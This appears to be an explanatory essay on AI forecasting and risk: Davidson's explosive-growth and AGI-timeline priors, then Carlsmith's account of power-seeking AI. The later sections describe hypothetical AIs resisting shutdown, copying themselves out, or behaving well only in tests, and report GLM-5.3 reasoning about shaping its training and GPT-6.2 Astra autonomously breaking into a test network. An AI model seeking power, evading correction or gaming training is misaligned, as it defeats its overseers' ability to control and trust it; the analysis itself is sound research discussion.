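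Jones and Davidson tried the case in which AI makes half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones said that output per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of two-thirds, got a fourfold rise. In the usual formula, if a share f of tasks becomes infinitely productive and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − f))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones's answer requires an elasticity of about 0.37. The formula also gives the share of tasks that AI would have to take over to allow ten years of 30% annual growth, about a 14-fold increase in output.

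| Elasticity of substitution | Output if AI makes half of tasks infinitely productive | Share of tasks needed for ten years at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 93% |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 73% |

Even Davidson's fourfold gain would support 30% annual growth for only about five years, and in his probability estimates he counted growth as explosive only if it lasted more than ten. The formula is somewhat too pessimistic because it ignores people who move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. But with any of these elasticities, automating most office work wouldn't produce explosive growth unless it also quickly led to automating much of the remaining work.

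Davidson thought AI probably would bring explosive growth, even if some tasks were hard to automate. A huge number of AI researchers could work on automating those tasks, and companies could reorganise to avoid them. Some people will always want a human priest or carer, but as long as one group doesn't mind using AI instead, that group's economy could grow explosively and come to make up most of total output. He also pointed out that the economy contains an enormous number of tasks, and no single one has yet stopped technological progress.

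Jones was sceptical that more machines would help even with tasks that AI can do. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but adding more cars doesn't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. Raising transport productivity a thousandfold would require inventing a much faster way to travel. AI might help with that, but research needs experiments as well as thought, and an AI scientist that needs a bigger particle accelerator will have to wait for someone to build it.

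In reply, Davidson looked for large gains that need few inventions. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average output per person would rise a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI systems could also give everyone as much expert medical advice, teaching or therapy as they wanted. Jones answered that poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix those. But he conceded that 30% growth was more plausible if it lasted only about a decade. That is close to Davidson's definition of explosive growth, so they disagreed less than it first seemed.

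### Physical and political limits

Technology can't improve forever, but Davidson notes that growth could be very fast even after technology stops improving. With full automation, output is a fixed multiple of capital, and the growth rate is that multiple times the share of output that people invest, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. If each dollar of machinery produced a dollar of goods a year, people reinvested 40% of output, and 5% of the machinery wore out each year, the economy would grow by 35% a year until some other input ran short.

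Each dollar of US capital now produces about 30 cents of output a year. At that rate, investing a fifth of output gives annual growth of about 6% before subtracting depreciation. For growth to reach 30% a year, AI workers would have to cost far less than the people they replace.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that AI workers could be cheap enough to cause explosive growth. Running 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, for a year cost about $15,000 in hardware at 2023 prices, while an average American worker produces well over $100,000 a year. In their model, the economy then grows by more than 30% a year if people save at least a fifth of output, even if technology never improves again. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and East Asian ones far more. The weak point is the $15,000 figure, which assumes software as efficient as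 the brain and leaves out the robot bodies AI would need for physical work such as laying bricks.

Political resistance may limit growth more than physical constraints do. Jones expected airlines, pilots, doctors and public-sector unions to fight changes that made their assets or skills worthless, as people already do at ordinary rates of growth. Davidson accepted that such resistance could cause long delays, but he thought that if even one region let AI automate its economy, the others would have to do the same or grow more slowly than it did. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise thought that regulation could prevent explosive growth only if governments cooperated worldwide for a long time.

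### Davidson's probability

Davidson's report gives two probabilities for explosive growth by 2100, and people often confuse them. In the main text he puts it at more than 10%. In an appendix he gives his best guess of about 30%, and adds that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

The 30% comes mainly from multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance of a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top human worker can do remotely, at about 45% by 2080. If such AI arrived, he saw an 80% chance that it would have a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen obstacle would prevent that growth. Multiplying these gives 27%. He then added a small chance of explosive growth without AI and rounded to 30%.

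Davidson took the 45% mostly from Cotra, giving her framework 70% of the weight, so his report is hardly independent support for her forecast. His report adds the 60%, but he had done very little research on the obstacles that factor into it.

He thought stagnation somewhat more likely than explosive growth. He gave a probability of about 40% to growth in output per person staying below 1.5% a year for the rest of the century, about 25% to growth between 1.5% and 5%, and about 8% to growth rising above 5% but not reaching 30%.

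Forecasts of AI progress have changed a lot since then. In late 2026, many forecasters think a virtual worker is very likely well before 2080. If you agree, you might replace his 45% with 90%. His method then gives about 54%, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about economics.

### Later models and the growth figures

Erdil and Besiroglu reached a similar estimate in 2023, putting the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They examined nine objections and found none decisive, partly because critics rarely say how much an obstacle would slow growth. Davidson's 30% includes the chance that advanced AI never arrives, though they describe it as conditional on such AI. His conditional figure was twice as high. Open Philanthropy also supported their work, so the two estimates are not entirely independent.

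Economic models still gave very different answers in 2026. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios with a historical trend of 2.07% a year. In two cautious ones, AI increases output by 7% or 1.25% over ten years, which is 0.68% or 0.12% a year. In another, growth rises steadily from the trend to 18% a year by 2045 and stays there. The cautious estimates and Davidson's report could both be right, because the estimates cover the next ten years, whereas Davidson was writing about AI that can replace people altogether.

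World growth in 2026 is still in the low single digits. That is evidence against Roodman's curve, which implies growth near 9% by now, but it is little evidence either way about the AI scenarios. If growth climbed evenly from 2.07% in 2026 to 18% in 2045, it would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points a year, so the first year or two would look like a normal period of strong growth.

Output may also be the wrong measure. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of an early draft of Davidson's report, the economist Anton Korinek pointed out that official statistics measure what people consume and invest. He imagines two islands, one of humans who sell oil and one of AIs who sell services. The AI economy nearly doubles every year, but the humans spend only a small part of their income on its services, and they pay more for energy because the AIs buy it too. Human output rises modestly or falls.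 Korinek considered this one of his central scenarios.

If he is right, transformative AI could arrive without meeting Cotra's test of a tenfold rise in growth. Yudkowsky holds a bleaker version of the same view, in which growth stays near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes this scenario, with growth following the path towards 18% until 2030 and falling to zero in 2031.

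## Forecasting AI from how long people have tried

Davidson's probability of explosive growth depended on a date for advanced AI that he took mostly from Cotra. Three months earlier, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, he had tried to forecast AGI without looking at how AI works. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year researchers met at Dartmouth College and founded the field. Each year this person learns only how many people are working on AI, how much computation they use and whether they have built AGI. Davidson asked what probability of AGI this person could reasonably hold in 2021. His definition of AGI also required it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

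The result is a *prior*, a probability to start from before considering more specific evidence, such as what the best AI systems can do. Davidson mostly gave it for the end of 2036, so that readers could compare it with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of 10%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

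Each year since 1956 without AGI counts as a failure. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next year, which is 1/66 after the 64 failures up to 2020. The probability of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

Davidson didn't trust this figure, which is twice Karnofsky's. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The 64 failures since then only partly correct for a starting estimate that was far too optimistic. The result also depends on the length of each trial. The probability of AGI within the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

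Laplace's rule also gives implausible results if you allow that AGI might be impossible. Suppose that in 1956 you gave this a 20% chance and used Laplace's rule for the other 80%. Under the rule, the chance of 64 straight failures is only 1 in 65, so by 2020 you would have to be 94% sure that AGI is impossible.

### The generalised rule

Davidson kept the idea of a constant but unknown chance of success and let the forecaster choose four inputs:

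- The *first-trial probability*, written 1/N, is the chance of success on the first attempt.
- The start date determines which failures count.
- The trial can be a calendar year, or a given increase in research or computation.
- The number of *virtual successes*, v, determines how slowly the forecaster loses confidence after failures.

After n failures, the probability of success on the next trial is:

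1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson chose v by asking how much failures should reasonably lower the estimate. Suppose you start at 1/100 and then see 50 failures, which isn't very surprising. Your estimate falls to 1/600 if v is 0.1, but only to 1/105 if v is 10. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1, which takes the estimate to 1/150.

When v is 1, the probability of success within the next m trials has a simple form:

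m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's main calendar-year case starts in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300. After 64 failures, the probability for the next year is 1/364. For the 16 years to 2036, it is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%.

### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. A value of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/3000 gives 0.5%. To help choose a value, Davidson looked at four *reference classes*, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way.

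He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he adjusted downwards and took 1/300 as a conservative estimate, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years. His optimistic estimate was 1/50, and he thought anything below 1/3000 was too pessimistic.

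Two other classes gave upper limits. The first was transformative technologies that scientists are trying to develop. If they are working on ten and you expect fewer than one to arrive in a decade, you can't give each a high chance. Davidson put this limit at roughly 1/100 a year. The second was technologies that transform work and society, which are rare. He assumed there had been two, allowed for technology now improving faster than it used to, and got a limit of 1/130. The last class was notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. It had the best data, but he thought it was the least relevant.

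Davidson called all of these arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, his post announcing the work, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, or to medicine that extends life faster than people age. Anyone who finds 4% by 2036 much too high for those needs to either lower their figure for AGI or explain why AGI is different. Davidson would explain that AGI has a large field with quickly growing resources working on it, and that human brains prove general intelligence is possible.

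### Counting researchers and computation

If a trial is one calendar year, it counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. Under this definition, a field that grows at a steady percentage rate has the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field has more.

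He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half trials. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 160 failures and the next 16 years as about 40 trials. The formula gives 40/499, or 8%, double the calendar-year figure.

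His third kind of trial was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. To compare computation with research, he used the study of image recognition that Cotra had relied on. Over seven years, better methods had halved the computation needed more than five times, while he estimated that total research effort had doubled about once. He concluded that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of computation.

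By his figures, the compute used in the largest training run doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. It would double another 11 times by 2036 if spending on one run reached $100 million, or 21 times if it reached $100 billion. These forecasts give a 7% and a 13% chance of AGI by 2036, respectively.

Davidson raised his central figure for computation to 15% by averaging in three other methods, which used numbers from Carlsmith and Cotra. One, the lifetime method, assumes even odds of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years, and gives 12%. Another, the evolution method, assumes even odds by the time a run matches the computation of the whole of evolution, and gives about 17%. The evolution method gives the higher probability, despite its far higher requirement, because the two methods start counting failures at different times. The lifetime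 method starts in 1956, and GPT-3 had already used about a third of a lifetime's computation, so the failure to build AGI greatly lowers the estimate. The evolution method starts only when a training run exceeds the computation a brain performs in two weeks, which had happened recently, so there were hardly any failures to count.

This makes the 15% less convincing evidence about computation, because much of the increase comes from ignoring earlier failures. It also makes the report less independent of Cotra's than it first appears, because Davidson's central estimate gives a quarter of the initial weight to the lifetime and evolution methods.

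### The final figures

Davidson combined the three kinds of trial and assigned some probability to AGI being impossible. He then gave more weight to the versions of the rule that made failure up to 2020 less surprising.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
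| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The probability rises slowly after 2036 because he assumed that the number of researchers would then grow by only about 4% a year and that spending on computation would stop growing. By his central figures, AGI is much more likely to come after 2100 than before. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion from December 2025, a commenter recalled that this report implied significantly later dates than Cotra's. People who say the two reports agree are usually considering only the years up to 2036.

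### Start dates and steps

The start date matters less than one might expect unless the first-trial probability is high. The table gives the probability of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year counts as one trial.

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
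| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

A year of the Bronze Age produced much less new technology than a year of the twentieth century, so Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. Even if the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, the weighted years before 1956 add up to only about 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this gave a forecast of about 3% for 2036.

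Another objection is that the chance of success should not be constant. In 1957 nobody could have built AGI, because too many earlier steps were missing. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, thought a constant chance was not at all reasonable for the whole history of attempts at a technology. Davidson had tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He kept the probability of success in the first 100 years at 25%, and the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast rose because success becomes less likely in the early decades, so more of the 25% falls in the later ones.

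This result depends on not knowing how many of the achievements remain. If you know that three independent ones are still missing after 64 years of trying, the probability drops sharply. Even under Laplace's over-optimistic rule, each has a 20% chance of being achieved by 2036, and the chance of achieving all three is 0.8%. Many sceptics in 2021 held something like this view, with common sense, planning and learning from few examples as the missing achievements. Davidson's method doesn't refute them, because he deliberately left out that kind of evidence.

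### What the reviewers thought

Davidson published three academic reviews with his replies. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson complained that readers of such papers have to search for key assumptions scattered through the text. The published report has a table of the main inputs near the start, but the assumption that one doubling of research is worth five doublings of computation comes much later.

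Another reviewer called the report the most serious attempt at the question so far but wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer mainly objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. You might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin you know is fair and to one you know nothing about, but the difference in what you know may affect what you should do. The reviewer preferred to keep several probabilities, each with a weight, and to choose the action that leaves the least room for regret.

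In his reply, Davidson gave an example in which spending on AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not spending is worth 1 either way. AGI is near on only one of five equally plausible views. Spending is therefore worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value keeps the money. But the largest possible regret is 1 from spending and 2 from not spending, so someone who minimises their largest possible regret spends it.

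A critic later argued that anyone who agreed with the reviews wouldn't use the report to guide decisions the way Karnofsky had. Davidson answered that the reviewers had objected to false precision, not to the estimate being too high or too low. The critic has a point, since one reviewer's complaint was about decisions. But in Davidson's example, a funder who followed that reviewer's rule would be more willing to spend on AI safety.

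### Whether past failure makes a near date absurd

People often dismissed near dates for AGI because researchers had been promising it since the 1950s and had always failed. Davidson showed that this argument is weaker than it sounds. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no past failures, the chance of success within 16 years is 16/315, or 5.1%. Including 64 years of failure lowers it only to 4.2%, because someone who expected AGI to take about 300 years wouldn't be surprised if it hadn't arrived after 64.

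An estimate of 1% by 2036 requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1500. That means believing in 1956, before anyone had failed, that AGI would probably take about 1,500 years. Some people may have good reasons to believe that, but the failures since 1956 aren't among them. Failure lowers the estimates more for people who were very optimistic at the start. If trials are counted from 1956, it tends to keep even high estimates for 2036 below about 15%.

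Karnofsky used the report in an essay on who bears the burden of proof in this debate, according to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. The report suits that purpose well because, if 8% is a reasonable starting point, someone who says 0.1% needs an argument as much as someone who says 50%. The report gives less support to Karnofsky's own estimate of 10%, which is slightly higher and is for transformative AI, an easier target than AGI.

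A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued for much earlier AGI dates. If the number of people thinking about AI keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of them will live within one doubling of its arrival, so someone thinking about AI today probably does too. At 11% annual growth, one doubling takes less than seven years. But the same reasoning would have led to the same forecast whenever the field was growing at that rate, so it would have been wrong for most of the field's history.

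### The prior in 2026

AGI in Davidson's sense had not arrived by December 2026, so there have been 70 failed yearly trials since 1956. Ten trials remain through the end of 2036, which makes the estimated probability of AGI by then 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, about 2.6%. It has fallen from 4.2% almost entirely because fewer years are left. The probability for a single year has fallen only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the probability for the next 16 years is still 4.2%.

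The version based on computation has changed more. Training compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year, according to the figures Alexander used to assess Cotra's forecast. Six years of growth at that rate is about 11 doublings, the total in Davidson's lower forecast for the whole period to 2036. If the growth continued for another ten years, Davidson's method of comparing computation with research would give a probability of AGI by 2036 of about 10%.

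Davidson expected readers to adjust the prior for what they knew. In 2021 the weaknesses of existing systems were a reason to lower the probability for the next few years. If you were sure that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. Surveys of experts and Cotra's forecast were reasons to raise the estimate.

He also wrote that a prior like this is little use when there is much better evidence, such as when a company has already announced the release date of its next phone. Nobody has announced a date for AGI, but by late 2026 forecasters can measure how long a task AI systems can complete and how much the systems speed up research. The person isolated since 1956 knows none of this and would still put the chance of AGI next year at about 1 in 370. Anyone who has used the systems should give that number very little weight.

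## The kind of AI system Carlsmith's report treats as dangerous

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines whether AI will be dangerous, a separate question from when transformative AI might arrive. Carlsmith first had to decide which AI systems he was worried about. "Transformative AI" didn't suit this purpose because it describes an effect on the world, and he was trying to forecast that effect. "AGI" was too vague, since people used it in so many ways that it sometimes meant little more than "the big AI thing".

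Carlsmith focused on systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He called them *APS systems*, for Advanced, Planning and Strategically aware.

### The three properties

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. The system has to do these tasks almost entirely without human help, but it needn't be good at everything. He deliberately set a low threshold that any dangerous system would have to meet, and accepted that some fairly harmless ones would too.

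*Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller knows roughly what each action will lead to and picks the actions with the results they prefer. A machine qualifies if it comes close enough to this that you can predict its behaviour by assuming it works the same way, even if its internal workings differ.

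DeepMind's program MuZero meets this test because it learns a model of a game such as chess and uses that model to plan its moves. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, also meets it, and some self-driving cars probably do too. A thermostat doesn't, because it keeps a room warm without any model of what its actions cause. A forest fire doesn't either, even if it spreads reliably.

Carlsmith was unsure whether AlphaStar plans in the relevant sense, because it follows long and flexible strategies in StarCraft but may not represent their distant consequences. He was also unsure about GPT-3, because one can't tell from its text whether anything like planning produced it. For example, if you ask GPT-3 for an excellent business plan, it may write one because such a plan is a likely continuation of your request, not because it is trying to make a business succeed.

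A planner has *strategic awareness* if it plans using a model of the world that is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans superbly but lacks this awareness, because its model covers only the Go board and not the computer it runs on or the people who could unplug it. Self-driving cars seem to lack it too, since they rely on maps and short-term predictions of traffic.

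### What the definition leaves out

Carlsmith tried to define the dangerous kind of AI system without assuming a single superintelligent machine that maximises one fixed goal and rapidly improves itself. Older accounts of the danger often featured such a machine, and critics had attacked every part of that description.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that advanced AI might consist of many specialised services rather than one agent with goals of its own. Under Carlsmith's definition, a collection of systems can count as a planner even if none of its parts does. He gives an example suggested by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had questioned the older arguments. A company automates its chief executive with four systems that together plan for profit, though none has the goal of running the company. One system predicts how a plan would affect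 long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into tasks.

This answers only part of Drexler's objection. In a system built from parts, people can do some steps themselves, such as approving each plan. Carlsmith agreed that this could be a valuable check but expected pressure to remove people as they became the slowest part of the process.

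Garfinkel and others had also complained that the case for AI danger kept shifting. Carlsmith agreed that it had shifted somewhat, but thought the main idea was still that very capable artificial agents with bad objectives might have reasons to take power from people. He didn't think that idea required an abrupt takeoff, so an APS system doesn't have to be able to modify itself or keep learning after training.

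Carlsmith also avoided describing AI systems as utility maximisers. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour, even a robot's random twitching, maximises some utility function, so knowing that an AI maximises one doesn't help much in predicting what it will do. An APS system can have messy objectives that change with the circumstances. It may plan only when someone gives it a task, and it could be a system that can only answer questions.

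With these omissions, the definition covers many more of the systems that companies might build, but it also covers systems with much weaker reasons to seize power. An AI that plans for one afternoon and then stops has little use for influence that takes years to build, and Carlsmith considered planners with long-term objectives the most clearly dangerous kind.

### Why planners might seek power

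Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to win an election would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither could finish the job if someone switched it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if the robot is "dead".

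Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had listed intermediate goals that would help almost any agent: surviving, keeping its objectives unchanged, improving its own abilities, and gaining better technology and more resources. The idea that agents with different objectives end up pursuing the same intermediate goals is called *instrumental convergence*.

The argument depends on all three properties. If a system doesn't plan, it doesn't choose actions for their results, so it won't seek power as a means to an end. If it lacks strategic awareness, it can't recognise a chance to gain power. If it lacks advanced capability, people can probably stop it. Carlsmith contrasts a system that has all three with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and isn't cleverer than the people containing it.

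He also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, and neither team earned anything for touching the blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barricades. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, so the hiders learned to take the ramp first. Controlling these objects had become valuable because it helped both teams. But this was a very simple world, it isn't clear how much the players were planning, and OpenAI seems to have designed the experiment to see whether they would discover tools.

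Power is useful almost by definition, but it is debatable whether a real AI system would seek it for that reason. Carlsmith claims that if an APS system plans in pursuit of bad objectives, we should expect it by default to seek power in some circumstances. He treats this as a generalisation that could have exceptions.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers meant it to supply town B as well. This may badly harm town B, but it doesn't threaten humanity. The system becomes much more worrying if it hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists operators who try to take back the grid.

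But it might never consider doing either, because developers will penalise any grab for power they notice, and a system might learn to ignore such plans. Garfinkel compared this to murder, which most people rarely consider as a way of getting what they want. Carlsmith answered that murder hardly ever serves people's objectives anyway. He thought it would be "a delicate dance" for the grid system to keep ignoring something that really would help it.

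Critics had also pointed out that many intelligent people show no great interest in power. Carlsmith replied that this depends on how hard power is for them to get. Most people have little reason to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI that could gain power easily might therefore behave differently from most people. The reply works, but it also suggests a remedy, because developers have some control over what an AI can gain and how easily.

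Other critics attributed human ambition to evolution, which often rewarded it directly. That doesn't answer the argument from usefulness, which applies to any planner, whatever its origins. A better version of the objection is that AI developers will be trying to build systems that don't seek power, whereas evolution had no such aim. The rest of the report is mainly about whether developers can succeed.

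### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith calls an AI's behaviour *misaligned* only if its designers didn't intend it and the cause is a problem with its objectives. An AI that misjudges a share price while trying to make money for its owner has made an ordinary mistake, so its behaviour isn't misaligned. He compares that kind of mistake to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company.

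Carlsmith calls a system *fully aligned* with respect to power-seeking if it wouldn't seek power in a misaligned way on any input that the laws of physics allow, and *practically aligned* if it doesn't do so on the inputs it will actually receive. An AI that would copy itself onto outside computers if it came across an administrator's password, but would otherwise behave well, isn't fully aligned. It is still practically aligned if it never comes across such a password.

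Neither standard requires an AI to share all its designers' values. A cleaning robot, for example, doesn't need the right political views. A system could meet the full standard by shutting itself down whenever it received an input it wasn't designed for. It also doesn't have to stay aligned if someone rewrites its internals, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could change that.

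Practical alignment is what matters in the end, and developers can pursue it by widening the range of inputs on which the system behaves well and by keeping other inputs away from it. The second approach works only if they can predict and control the inputs the system receives, and that becomes harder once millions of people are using it. Carlsmith thought it was at least a red flag if there were any possible circumstances in which a system would seize power from its makers.

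The distinction between full and practical alignment also affects how much a safety test can establish. One bad result shows that a system isn't fully aligned, but good results support practical alignment only if the test resembles the situations the system will face after release. A strategically aware system might be able to tell a test from real use.

### Doubts about the definition

Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that the economy can do without APS systems. Translating languages and classifying proteins didn't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, and specialised systems may need less of either. He noted that people had often been wrong when they predicted that an AI would need an ability because humans use it for the same task. For instance, someone might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of the world, but self-driving cars had very little.

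He still thought planning would be extremely useful for work such as running experiments or selling products, where there is little room for trial and error. Planning might also arise unintentionally, if training a system to predict text or do some other harmless task produced a planner. Or the cheapest way of building AI might produce systems that plan, and people would accept the planning to get AI they could afford. This first doubt has weakened a good deal since 2021, because AI companies now deliberately build and sell agents that carry out long tasks.

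A harder problem is that "planning" may only loosely describe what happens inside a neural network. Carlsmith considered this one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. The argument depends on a strong sense of the word, in which we can expect a system to seek power if it has bad objectives and can see that power would serve them. An AI might plan only in a weaker sense, writing down steps and following them without such a consistent connection between its objectives and its actions. Someone who shows that an AI plans in the weaker sense could easily, but mistakenly, infer from this that it will seek power.

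Carlsmith considered making the argument without the concept of planning, but thought it was stronger with it. Without planning, the argument is that a system that reliably produces some result in many complicated situations might also do so in a new situation where that requires gaining power. This prediction is less convincing if training rewarded the result only when the system didn't visibly seek power.

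Carlsmith admitted that the bar for capability is also imprecise, because which skills bring power depends on what everyone else can do. An AI that hacks better than any human may gain little if its targets use equally good AI to defend themselves. For readers who wanted a sharper threshold, he suggested the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He didn't adopt this threshold himself, because he thought the danger could arise earlier.

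Later writers also changed the conditions. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, requires capability, "goal-directedness" and "situational awareness". Her goal-directed systems pursue goals consistently over long periods. This is stricter than Carlsmith's condition, which a system can meet while working on a single task. By situational awareness she means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. At the time, she found no public example of misaligned power-seeking. One researcher told her that existing systems probably weren't goal-directed enough to show it.

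### Whether the systems of late 2026 qualify

Recent systems meet the agentic planning condition most clearly. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network that, unlike the institute's earlier test network, had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed attempts.

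*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. You could predict much of this by assuming the model was trying to get into the network and choosing steps that would help, which is all Carlsmith requires. It is less clear that the models meet Hadshar's stricter test, since they were pursuing a goal someone had just given them.

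Both models partly meet the condition of advanced capability. Carlsmith's list includes hacking. OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability is "Critical", and one criterion for it is that a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. The institute thinks its results support that rating for both models. But an APS system has to outperform the best humans, and the institute didn't have human experts attack the same network.

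Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits of the test. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. People had spent five months building and securing it. Some news coverage contrasted this with the model's fastest time, about five hours, but the five months don't measure how fast a human could break in. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which matters for judging the public versions but not for whether the underlying systems have the ability.

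Some evidence suggests that the best humans are still ahead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the earlier of the two models against real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite, which would be a fair sign of a gap if top human hackers can solve the Elite ones. Outside hacking, METR's time horizons show that leading models can finish long software tasks, but not whether they do them better than the best people.

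Current AI systems also partly meet the strategic awareness condition, though how fully they meet it is disputed. The leading chatbots can easily explain what an AI might do with more computing power, or what might happen if it resisted being switched off. The condition also requires a system to use this knowledge when it plans, which is harder.

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found some evidence of this at Apollo Research. While reading records of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later training. In some cases it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and so become more likely, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the test scenarios didn't mention training.

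GLM-5.3's reasoning about protecting its objectives is close to what the argument for instrumental convergence predicts, because Bostrom's list of useful intermediate goals includes keeping one's objectives unchanged. The objectives it was protecting seemed to be the ones its developers wanted, but a model with bad objectives could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving well during training. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of GLM-5.3's efforts during training to work out what would earn a reward. If so, it may be a learned routine rather than a broad understanding of power. The model also reasoned this way only occasionally, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its actions.

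This evidence also comes from different systems. The hacking tests used OpenAI's models, while the reasoning about training came from GLM-5.3, which may be much worse at hacking. But companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so it would be surprising if only GLM-5.3 reasoned like this.

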